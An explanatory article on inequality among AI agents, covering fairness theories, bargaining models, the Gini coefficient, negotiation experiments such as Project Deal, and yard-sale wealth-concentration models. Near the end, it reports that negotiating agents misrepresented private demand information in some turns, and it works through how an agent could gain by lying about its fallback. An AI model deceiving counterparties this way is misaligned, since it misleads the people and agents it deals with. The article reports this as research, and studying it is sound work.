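# Inequality among AI agents and conflict between groups of machines

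## What makes AI agents unequal, and when is inequality unfair?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings, usually through software tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Most agents today combine a language model, which is a system trained to predict text, with software that gives the model memory, tools and the ability to plan. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the most capable and widely used agents so far.

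AI agents deployed by many different people and firms bid in the same markets, negotiate with one another and queue for the same computers. They are seldom equal. One may run on a better model, have a larger budget or better information, or belong to an owner who runs a thousand more like it. This raises the questions of whether such gaps are fair, whether they grow, and whether they could cause conflict between groups of machines.

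### Agents, principals and shared environments

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, while some recent ones apply only to systems built on language models. All seven include autonomy, the capacity to act without step-by-step direction from outside. Any remaining direction comes from the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The principal is usually a person or organisation, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that it can be another AI system.

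An environment is shared when two or more agents can perceive and change it, so that what one does alters what the others can do. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same second-hand camera on an auction site. Each tells an agent the most they would pay, and the agents watch the listing and bid. Ana and Ben are the principals, the site is the shared environment, and every bid from Ana's agent raises the price that Ben's agent has to beat. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version in which two holidaymakers' assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. The assistant that yields receives compensation from the other in a virtual currency, which it can then spend on a request its user cares about more.

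Ana's agent is buying the camera for her. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be free to send agents online in their place, and describe an agent as the means by which its principal exercises an entitlement they already hold. On this view, inequality between Ana's agent and Ben's is inequality between Ana and Ben in a new form. The best-developed account of the subject starts from this view, although it leaves some things out.

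### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for gaps in power and results that can open up between people because of differences in their access to AI agents. They sort these gaps along three dimensions: whether people have agents, how good the agents are, and how many they have.

Availability is whether a person or organisation can use an agent at all. It depends on structural conditions, such as whether anyone sells the agent locally, whether the law allows it and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. It also depends on accessibility, which covers price, digital skills, language support and ease of use. Access to a language model does not guarantee access to a working agent, because the surrounding software is new, complex and controlled by a few providers. Not every gap in use reflects a barrier, since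 some people decline to use agents for ethical or practical reasons.

Quality concerns the single agent, and Sharp and colleagues divide it into five parts:

- Core intelligence is the agent's knowledge of the world and its ability to reason, plan and solve problems.
- Speed covers both how quickly the agent responds and how much data it can process.
- Reliability is how consistently it performs from one task to the next.
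- Tool use is its ability to reach and work with outside systems, such as databases, live data feeds or physical machinery.
- Disposition is its behavioural tendency. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.

These parts can change independently. Core intelligence may become cheap for everybody while a few firms still control access to the databases and services that make an agent useful. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because core intelligence determines how hard a task an agent can take on, and an agent without tools can only give advice.

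Quantity is the number of agents that one principal can run. More agents can pursue several routes to a goal in parallel. Without any increase in her budget, Ana could use a hundred agents to search a hundred sites for a cheaper camera while Ben's single agent searched one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which performance on complex tasks rose with the number of agents, with larger gains on harder tasks. The gains from adding agents can shrink sharply, however, when the agents are much alike, because their outputs overlap. Several limited agents that differ in their models, tools or roles may outperform one more advanced agent, so quantity can sometimes make up for lower quality.

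Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to treat unequal access to AI agents differently from unequal access to computers or broadband. The first is scalable delegation. A person who runs many agents at once is closer to an employer with a workforce than to a worker with a better tool. The second is direct competition. Agents bid, plan and negotiate against each other, so the outcome no longer depends on how well the people choose.

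Competition between agents is not entirely new, since trading algorithms have competed directly with one another in stock markets for years, at speeds no human can follow. Tomašev and colleagues draw on that history themselves. The breadth would be new. They imagine "high-frequency negotiation" spreading into everyday life, with assistants constantly haggling over bookings and purchases. They suggest that a better agent could then be worth more than a better human negotiator is now, because there would be so many negotiations. Early experiments suggest that the more capable agent tends to get the better deal.

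None of this has to favour those who are already ahead. Pattison and colleagues say that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Sharp and colleagues agree that agents could narrow existing gaps, but say that formally equal access may still produce unequal benefits, because some people are better at directing agents than others. People with few alternatives are also likely to rely more on their agents, and so to suffer more when the service is poor or stops. The size of these effects is unknown. The framework is a classification, and Sharp and colleagues say that much of the technology likely to drive agentic inequality remains unmeasured. They would like to see indicators such as deployment rates by income and the performance gap between free and premium agents.

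### Differences between the agents themselves

Availability describes whether people have access to an agent, so it doesn't distinguish between agents already bidding at the auction, which are all available to somebody. Those agents can still differ in quality and in how many allies they have. Tomašev and colleagues add budgets, computing power, data and information. Two further differences need separate discussion because they can arise between exact copies of the same system.

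The first is unequal knowledge. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same product, with the same model and tools. If only Ana's agent has learned the lowest price the seller will accept, the two agents are unequal in a way that no test of quality would detect. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, lists information asymmetries between agents as a factor in three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different but overlapping goals compete harmfully; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that people do not want.

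The other source of inequality is an agent's position in the system. Many systems contain an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and assigns the pieces to subagents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives a Claude orchestrator the role of operator or user for its Claude subagents. These roles otherwise belong to the businesses and people who instruct the model. What a subagent sends back counts as information for the orchestrator to weigh, not as an instruction, so only the orchestrator has authority over the other, even though the same model may fill both roles. Position also tends to produce unequal knowledge, since whoever writes the instructions decides how much of the larger task to explain.

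### Putting a number on inequality

The Gini coefficient is a common summary of inequality in quantities that can be counted, such as money or hours of computing time. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one party has everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists it among the standard measures of inequality in income and wealth.

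One way to compute it is to take the average gap between two holders and divide by twice the average holding. For *n* agents with holdings *x* and mean holding *m*:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × m)

For example, if four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of computing time, the gaps between the six pairs are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. Counting each pair in both directions gives 200. Dividing by 16 (four times four, which includes each agent's zero gap from itself) gives an average gap of 12.5. The Gini coefficient is this average gap divided by twice the mean holding of 25, or 12.5 / 50 = 0.25. If one agent held everything, the coefficient would be 0.75, the highest value possible for four agents. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

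Very different distributions can have the same coefficient. Holdings of 0, 40, 40 and 40 also give 0.25, and so do holdings of 20, 20, 20 and 60. In the first case one agent has nothing while the others have equal shares, and in the second one agent has three times as much as each of the others. Anyone worried about conflict would want to know which case they were looking at, and whether the agents with less all belonged to the same group. The coefficient also doesn't measure position in a hierarchy. An orchestrator and its subagents may use identical amounts of computing time even though the orchestrator gives all the orders.

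### From inequality to inequity

The word "equal" can describe or prescribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) compares it with "thin", which describes a person but becomes a judgment against a norm when we call them "too thin". A Gini coefficient of 0.25 describes how unequal a distribution is. An inequity is an inequality that is unfair by some stated standard, and we can't get that standard from a measurement.

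The oldest candidate comes from Aristotle, who held that like cases should be treated alike and that shares should be proportional to whatever makes the cases differ. If the four agents have jobs sized in the ratio 1:2:3:4, then a split of 10, 20, 30 and 40 is proportionally equal. An even split of 25 each would give the smallest job more than it needs and the largest too little. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about people, warning that an agent that treats everyone the same can disadvantage those who need more help. If the four jobs are the same size, the unequal split looks arbitrary. Many philosophers hold that the burden of proof then falls on whoever defends the unequal shares, a principle known as the presumption of equality.

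Aristotle's formula leaves open which differences count and who has a claim in the first place. The usual candidates for relevant differences are need, prior rights, performance and efficiency. With AI agents, it is much harder to decide who has a claim than which differences count.

### Unfair to the principals

The most familiar answer is that inequality between agents is unfair when it is unfair to the people they act for. If one firm owns all four agents, the split of 10, 20, 30 and 40 wrongs nobody, however arbitrary it is, because the firm has only allocated its own resources badly. If the agents belong to four customers who paid the same fee for the same service, the customer whose agent received 10 units has grounds to complain.

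Tomašev and colleagues borrow a precise standard of fairness, the envy test, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with the same amount of currency and bids for what they want. The result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose AI agents bid for a camera on behalf of Ana and Ben, who have 100 credits each. The camera is worth 60 credits to Ana and 80 to Ben. If both agents bid competently, Ben wins at about 61. Ana would value his camera and remaining 39 credits at 99, so she prefers her own 100 and the result passes the test. But if Ben's agent is slow and misses the close of the auction, Ana might win at 50. Ben would then prefer the camera and Ana's remaining 50 credits, worth 130 to him, to his own 100, so the result fails the test even though both started with equal money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge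 that equal budgets do not cancel the advantage of a more capable agent.

Sharp and colleagues do not commit to a standard. They observe that societies already tolerate very large differences in who can afford a good lawyer, and that it is unclear whether the autonomy and number of agents call for stricter rules. One proposal they find promising would guarantee everyone an agent of sufficient quality, even if others can deploy better ones or more of them. This demands less than the envy test, since Ben could have an adequate agent and still lose the camera to a faster one.

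It is also not obvious that the agents themselves should correct for inequality between the parties. Anthropic wants Claude, when it negotiates for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. An agent built on this model favors its principal by design, much as a lawyer favors a client. If so, fairness between principals has to come mostly from the rules of the market or from agents that are reasonably well matched.

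### Unfair to the agents

Another view is that a bad split wrongs the agent that receives less. This makes sense only if agents have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that if it is possible to build an AI system that does not differ from human beings in any relevant respect, that system would deserve similar moral consideration, because one entity can deserve more consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them accounts for it. The usual objections are that a machine would always lack something crucial, such as consciousness or creativity, that it does not belong to our species, that it can be copied, or that it owes us its existence. The paper answers the first objection by arguing that future technology may take many forms, and that it is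 rash to rule all of them out in advance.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion using the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people are full and equal members of society because they have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the ability to feel pleasure or pain, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. Defenders of the moral standing of AI disagree about which machines would have it, however. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* claims that a system with no conscious experience at all falls far short of being a person.

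Whatever is true of possible machines, the case that current ones have moral status is weak. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current agents have the two moral powers, and expect these powers to appear only if developers deliberately build them in. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents are not known to have beliefs and desires in the sense philosophers of action have usually required. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has, or will ever have, some kind of consciousness or moral status.

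Philosophers who take human equality for granted still disagree about what grounds it, and better machines would not remove this further difficulty. According to an older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some extend equal status to all and only human beings, others to all persons, including any non-human ones, and others to some sentient animals as well. The encyclopedia's *Egalitarianism* describes Andrea Sangiovanni's approach, which starts from the observation that being treated as an inferior is especially harmful to humans, and so avoids the search for a shared trait. On that basis, an AI agent would have a claim to equality only if inferior treatment harmed it too, which is disputed.

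Even if agents have moral standing, it is unclear who should get an equal share. If each agent is owed the same amount, an owner can get more by running more copies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that artificial persons could have equal standing with humans without identical treatment, because of differences like this in personal identity and in the conditions for continued existence. They also doubt that something that runs for a few minutes could be a person at all, because Rawls attributes the moral powers to people over a complete life. So the figures 10, 20, 30 and 40 would not be enough to show an injustice. It remains open whether agents can be wronged and, if they can, what an equal share would be.

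### Unfair to nobody

People can also care about unequal treatment without thinking that it wrongs anyone. Philosophers distinguish valuing equality for itself from valuing it for its effects, and the second requires no view about the inner life of machines. An engineer who finds one server overloaded and another idle will rebalance them without believing that the overloaded one was wronged.

Inequality might also change how language-model agents behave. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents trained to mimic human decisions may take on human biases, and people who believe they have been treated unfairly often cooperate less or retaliate. An agent might reproduce some of that behaviour whether or not it feels anything. For a firm that owns all four agents in the example, this would be the only reason to care how the computing time was divided, and it would be a good reason only if the agent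 with 10 units worked differently after learning that another had 40.

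## What does a stronger or better-informed agent gain from a weaker one?

A deal between two agents usually leaves both sides better off. If a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $70, any price in between benefits both, and the price determines how they split the $40 difference. A stronger agent can take more of that $40 for its principal. Bargaining theory gives several reasons why it might, and a few recent experiments have measured how much language-model agents gain this way.

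### Nash's bargaining solution

An agent can get the larger share of a deal without being better at negotiating. Suppose two agents can have 100 hours of computing time if they agree on how to divide it. Without a deal, the first can get 10 hours from another supplier and the second can get 30. These amounts are called their disagreement points.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable agreement. Neither side should be able to do better without making the other worse off. Two sides in identical positions should get equal shares. The result should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen should not change the result. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement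 points, which are what each side gets if they fail to agree.

If the first agent gets *x* hours, the second gets 100 − *x*, and the product is:

(*x* − 10) × (100 − *x* − 30) = (*x* − 10) × (70 − *x*)

The product of the two gains is largest at *x* = 40, where each agent gains 30 hours and the product is 900. An even split of 50 and 50 would give gains of 40 and 20, and a product of 800. So the agents settle on 40 and 60. A quicker way to get the same answer is to give each agent the hours it could have had without the other, which total 40, and split the remaining 60 equally.

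Each extra hour in an agent's fallback adds half an hour to its share of the deal. If the first agent finds a supplier who offers 30 hours instead of 10, the split becomes 50 and 50, and the first agent gains 10 hours. It would gain the same amount if the second agent's fallback dropped from 30 to 10, so an agent has as much to gain from worsening the other side's alternatives as from improving its own.

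Skill doesn't affect this result because Nash assumed both sides were fully rational. Economists often add it back as a bargaining weight between 0 and 1, which gives the first agent 10 + 60 × weight hours. A weight of 0.5 gives the original 40 hours, and a weight of 0.6 gives 46. The weight represents one side's advantage but not the reason for it.

### Rivals, information, patience and offers

The most direct way to improve a fallback is to find someone else to deal with. In the earlier auction, the camera was worth 80 credits to Ben and 60 to Ana. If Ben were the only buyer and the seller had no other use for the camera, Nash's solution would put the price at 40. With Ana bidding too, the seller can refuse anything below about 60. Looking for alternatives takes people time, and agents may greatly reduce that time. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes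 AI agents that can search, negotiate and buy for their principals.

Buyers that can easily compare sellers can do those sellers serious harm, even without bargaining. In a simulation in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sold the same good for 365 simulated days, and each consumer simply bought from the cheapest firm it could see. Some of the firms ran software designed to stabilise the market. When each consumer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms were enough to bring the bankruptcy rate down to between 13% and 20%, depending on the model. When each consumer compared all five, the rate stayed above 65% even if every firm ran the stabilising software, because the firms kept undercutting one another.

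An agent can also gain from private information. A buyer's agent that knows the seller would accept $30 for the bike can offer $35 and call it a final offer, provided the seller doesn't know that the buyer would pay $70. Private information can also prevent a deal, which is why theories of war include it as a cause of fighting.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents giving away their information advantage. Pairs of agents negotiated over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Buyers were instructed not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then aimed for that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. Overpayment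 was most common when the budget was 20% above retail. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, avoided overpaying.

Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. They tended to accept the first price they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. So a richer principal could get a worse deal from the same agent.

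A more patient agent can get a better deal because it loses less from delay. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a deal in the next round is worth 90% as much as a deal now to a patient agent, but only 40% as much to an impatient one. The patient agent's share is *p* when it makes the first offer, and the impatient agent's share is *q* when it does. If the impatient agent rejects an offer, it can get *q* in the next round, which is worth 0.4*q* to it now. The patient agent therefore has to offer only 0.4*q*, so *p* = 1 − 0.4*q*. By the same reasoning, *q* = 1 − 0.9*p*. Solving these equations shows that the patient agent gets about 94% when it goes first and about 84% when it goes second.

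Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether language models behave like this. Their agents negotiated supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Each agent's prompt stated how much a round of delay would cost each side. Nine models each played against a copy of themselves. Buyers took 71% of the gains when they were much more patient than the seller and 40% when they were much less patient. A theoretical benchmark that accounts for the buyer's private information gave about 91% and 13%. The models' results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

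Liang and Xu's four experimental factors explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. The rest of the variation came from chance and from things outside the four factors, such as which company made the model.

An agent can also gain more by making better offers. Liang and Xu paired the top models of three companies against each other. Google's Gemini-3-Pro typically opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the gains, and got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. When selling, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max tended to respond with a modest markup on its costs and kept only 27%. Liang and Xu noticed these habits by reading the models' reasoning and did not test whether they caused the results. Qwen3-Max is a highly capable model, so general ability is a poor guide to how well a model bargains against another company's model.

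### Project Deal

The best evidence from a market with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval.

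Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. Participants learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

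Random assignment makes the comparison informative. The same person, with the same belongings and the same instructions, could have a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another, so the model is the most likely explanation for a consistent difference between the two. Anthropic published these estimates in April 2026:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
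| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. At the usual 0.05 cut-off, the effects on prices and on the number of deals are statistically significant, but the effect on the chance of selling an item is not quite significant. The price effects are substantial relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of about $20.

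Individual items show how the gap could arise. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic chose these examples, and their price differences are much larger than the average. The average estimates may also be somewhat too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because the company randomised the models but not which deals took place.

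The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the full set of trades Opus made for them higher, and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out. That is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so a real preference could easily have gone undetected. People may also care more about what they got than about paying two dollars less for it. For example, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which would have been a poor purchase even at a lower price.

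The participants were employees of an AI company who volunteered to trade with their colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because he would see the other people at work. Both models came from Anthropic, and most of the sums were small. Companies that negotiate for profit might push a weaker agent harder, or might put more effort into protecting their own.

### Strong against weak in simulated markets

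Zhu and colleagues compared models that were much further apart in ability. In their baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested, bargained against a copy of itself. They then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Across 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and weaker sellers accepted 7% to 14% less.

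These are percentages of the price, so the sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage. A seller who pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100 makes $20. If the seller's agent settles for 14% less, the price is $86 and the profit falls to $6.

In this experiment, the seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Switching buyer models against a GPT-3.5 seller changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while switching seller models against a GPT-3.5 buyer changed it by up to 14.9 points.

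Liang and Xu ran a similar test in 2026 with two more closely matched models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 took 52% of the gains when buying from GPT-5-mini and 65% when selling to it. As a seller, it held out almost half a round longer than GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu also ran each model against a copy of itself. Comparing the two sets of results shows that, against GPT-5.2, a seller who used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 lost about 14 percentage points of the gains, while a buyer lost only about 3.

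That looks like the imbalance between sellers and buyers that Zhu and colleagues found, but it doesn't hold generally. Against GPT-5-mini, buyers gained about 10 points from using the stronger model and sellers gained about 7. In Project Deal, the advantage was almost the same in both roles.

In all three experiments, when both models came from the same company, the stronger one got better terms whether it was buying or selling. Zhu and colleagues found this across six sizes of Qwen model, Liang and Xu with the two OpenAI models, and Anthropic with the two versions of Claude. Liang and Xu's results for Qwen3-Max show that the pattern can fail to hold between models from different companies. They also warn that the exact shares apply to the model versions they tested and will change as companies update them.

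In Liang and Xu's experiment, the stronger agent got a larger share without causing more negotiations to fail. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini reached agreement in all 480 negotiations, and their total gains were about as large as those of equally matched pairs. GPT-5-mini's principal would have received a bigger share with a better agent, but nothing without a deal.

Weak agents can also lose money when nobody stronger is involved. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would make a loss. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, at least one side accepted such a contract in 19% of negotiations for the most basic models, 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the top models. Usually the mistake was a buyer agreeing to pay more than it could expect to earn. Zhu and colleagues found similar errors. The smallest Qwen model in their main comparison went over its budget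 in about 12% of cases, while several stronger models did so in less than 3%.

### Is the model or the instruction more important?

If the model determines the outcome, giving everyone the same model would remove most of the inequality. Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that the quality of the model mattered much more than instructions to bargain aggressively. Claude read the participants' interviews and identified those who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and their agents did not pay significantly less when buying.

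*Agentic Interactions*, a study of used-car sales by Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests the opposite. Participants wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus based on how much of the $4,000 difference their agents captured. Nash's solution would split the difference evenly, at a price of $20,000. Many results fell at that even split, and others clustered at zero, which is what both sides earn without a deal.

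Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste or attitudes to risk should not have affected the results. The outcomes still depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and embeddings (numerical representations of text) explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), when agents negotiated a sale for people, outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated it themselves. The people's gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about either. The study uses "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals effectively. Differences in this ability would limit how much giving everyone a basic agent could even out results.

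A large MIT competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), also suggests that instructions matter. Liang and Xu report that it included 182,812 negotiations between agents prompted by 286 people, and they cite it as evidence that the strategy in the prompt is a central influence on results.

The car study and Project Deal disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of instruction. Anthropic looked at whether people had asked for an aggressive style, while people in the car study could write and refine an entire strategy. Even in Project Deal, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, and almost all of this came from setting asking prices about $26 higher than everyone else's. An asking price is also an instruction, but its effect here is hard to judge because people ask more for things that are worth more, and Anthropic did not assign negotiating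 styles or prices at random.

Liang and Xu make the most direct comparison because they controlled both the model and part of the prompt. In negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing the two sides' stated patience moved the buyer's share from 26% to 67%. Swapping which model bought and which sold changed it by about 17 percentage points. When the buyer lost little from delay, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt described them as less patient than their principals were.

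Telling an agent to be tough therefore seems to have little effect, while telling it what to ask for and how long to hold out can matter at least as much as the choice of model. This conclusion is tentative because it combines evidence from small trades between colleagues, negotiations over a single car and a simplified supply contract.

### Judging what other agents say

An agent also needs to judge whether the other side is telling the truth about its fallback. In the computing-time example, suppose the second agent convinces the first that it could get 50 hours elsewhere, when it could get only 30. Nash's solution then splits the time 30 and 70 instead of 40 and 60, so the second agent gains 10 hours by lying.

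Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes two experiments on how well agents judge information. In the first, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

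Anthropic compared the agents with a policy of trusting every report. Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models, a less capable line, fell to about 62%.

The second experiment tests whether a group can use a fact that only one member knows. Four agents discuss a decision with two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then vote. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, but facts known only to individual members should be enough to change the decision. To succeed, a member has to recognise that its private information matters and share it, and the others have to take it seriously even though the shared facts favour the other option.

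Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups of the other models did so in between 17% and 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' problem was in sharing and weighing the facts. Making the agents more suspicious would not solve this. It might help them catch the lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss the one agent that had important information.

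These experiments test how well agents judge information, not whether a rival can exploit them. The lying scout follows a script and gains nothing from its lies, and the four group members share the goal of finding the right answer. A weaker model that accepts false reports might also accept a seller's false claim to have another buyer, but neither experiment tested this.

In Zhu and colleagues' negotiation study, sellers used the information to raise the price when buyers revealed their budgets. Liang and Xu classified their negotiating agents' reasoning and found that buyers who knew demand was high pretended it was low in an average of about 14% of their turns, to keep the seller from charging more. It is unclear how much these buyers gained from knowing more, because the buyer was better informed than the seller in every negotiation, so there was no equally informed pair to compare them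 with.

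## Do gaps between agents widen by themselves?

An agent that gets a slightly better price on every deal has more to spend on the next one. If having more makes it easier to get more, a small lead can grow into a large one. This process is called cumulative advantage, and it doesn't require one agent to be better than another. In one simple model of exchange, equally able agents make only fair bets with each other, and one of them ends up with everything.

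### The yard-sale model

Chakraborti proposed the yard-sale model in 2002. Agents meet in pairs and toss a fair coin for a fixed share of the poorer one's wealth. Suppose the share is 20%, and an agent with 100 credits meets one with 1,000. If the poorer agent wins the first toss, it has 120. The next stake is 24, so if it then loses, it has 96. If it loses first, it has 80, and winning the next stake of 16 also brings it to 96. A win and a loss, in either order, leave the poorer agent with 4% less than it started with.

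Every bet is still fair. After two tosses, the poorer agent is equally likely to have 144, 96, 96 or 64 credits, which average 100. But it has lost money in three of the four cases. An agent that stayed the poorer one throughout and won 50 of 100 tosses would have about 13 credits left.

The richer agent stakes only 2% of its wealth on the first toss. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) attributes the bias to the rich risking a smaller fraction of their wealth, so they can lose more often without losing their position.

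*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) proves that, with probability 1, the wealth converges on a single owner. Each agent's expected wealth stays constant, so its chance of becoming that owner equals its starting share of the wealth. The agent that starts with 100 of the 1,100 credits has a 1 in 11 chance. Making agents more cautious about risk doesn't change their chances.

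Better odds for the poorer agent help only if they are good enough. Under a rule in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012), wealth still concentrates if the poorer agent's typical growth per toss is negative. With 20% stakes and a probability *p* of winning, that means:

1.2^*p* × 0.8^(1 − *p*) < 1

This holds until *p* reaches about 55%. At 52%, the poorer agent gains 0.8% per toss on average, but a few very lucky runs account for that average, and most poor agents still get poorer.

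Whether gaps widen depends heavily on the rules of exchange. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that if the agent that pays stakes a share of its own wealth, the rich have more to lose and the distribution stabilizes. But no profit-seeking agent would accept those terms with a poorer one. If the share were a fifth, an agent with 1,000 credits would risk 200 to win 20 from an agent with 100. According to *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020), taxing wealth and sharing out the proceeds also prevents total concentration. *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (Banerjee, 2025) found that inequality fell when larger groups pooled their money and split it again at random, partly because the rule limited how much one agent could take. In a group of three, the limit was two-thirds of the pot.

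Real trade differs from all of these models because it can leave both sides better off. The yard-sale model shows that wealth can concentrate without any difference in ability, but it doesn't predict how fast this would happen among AI agents. The speed depends on the stakes. A poor agent that wins as often as it loses will lose half its wealth in 34 tosses if it bets 20% of its wealth each time, and in about 14,000 tosses if it bets 1%. An agent that trades all day might make that many bets, though few people ever would.

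### Turning earnings into computing power

In the yard-sale model, having more money doesn't make a trader more skilled. But an AI agent's earnings could buy computing power to run a better model, longer reasoning or more copies of the agent. That could increase earnings, and the principal could spend the profit on computing power again.

Whether this loop widens the gap in relative terms depends on the returns. Suppose one agent has 100 hours of computing time and another has 400, and both spend all their profits on more:

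- If both earn 10%, they end up with 110 and 440 hours. The gap has grown from 300 to 330 hours, but the ratio is still 4 to 1 and the Gini coefficient is unchanged.
- If the larger agent earns 15% because scale makes it more effective, the result is 110 and 460, and the ratio grows.
- If four times the computing time only doubles the profit, so that the agents earn 10 and 20 hours, the result is 110 and 420, and the smaller agent catches up slightly.

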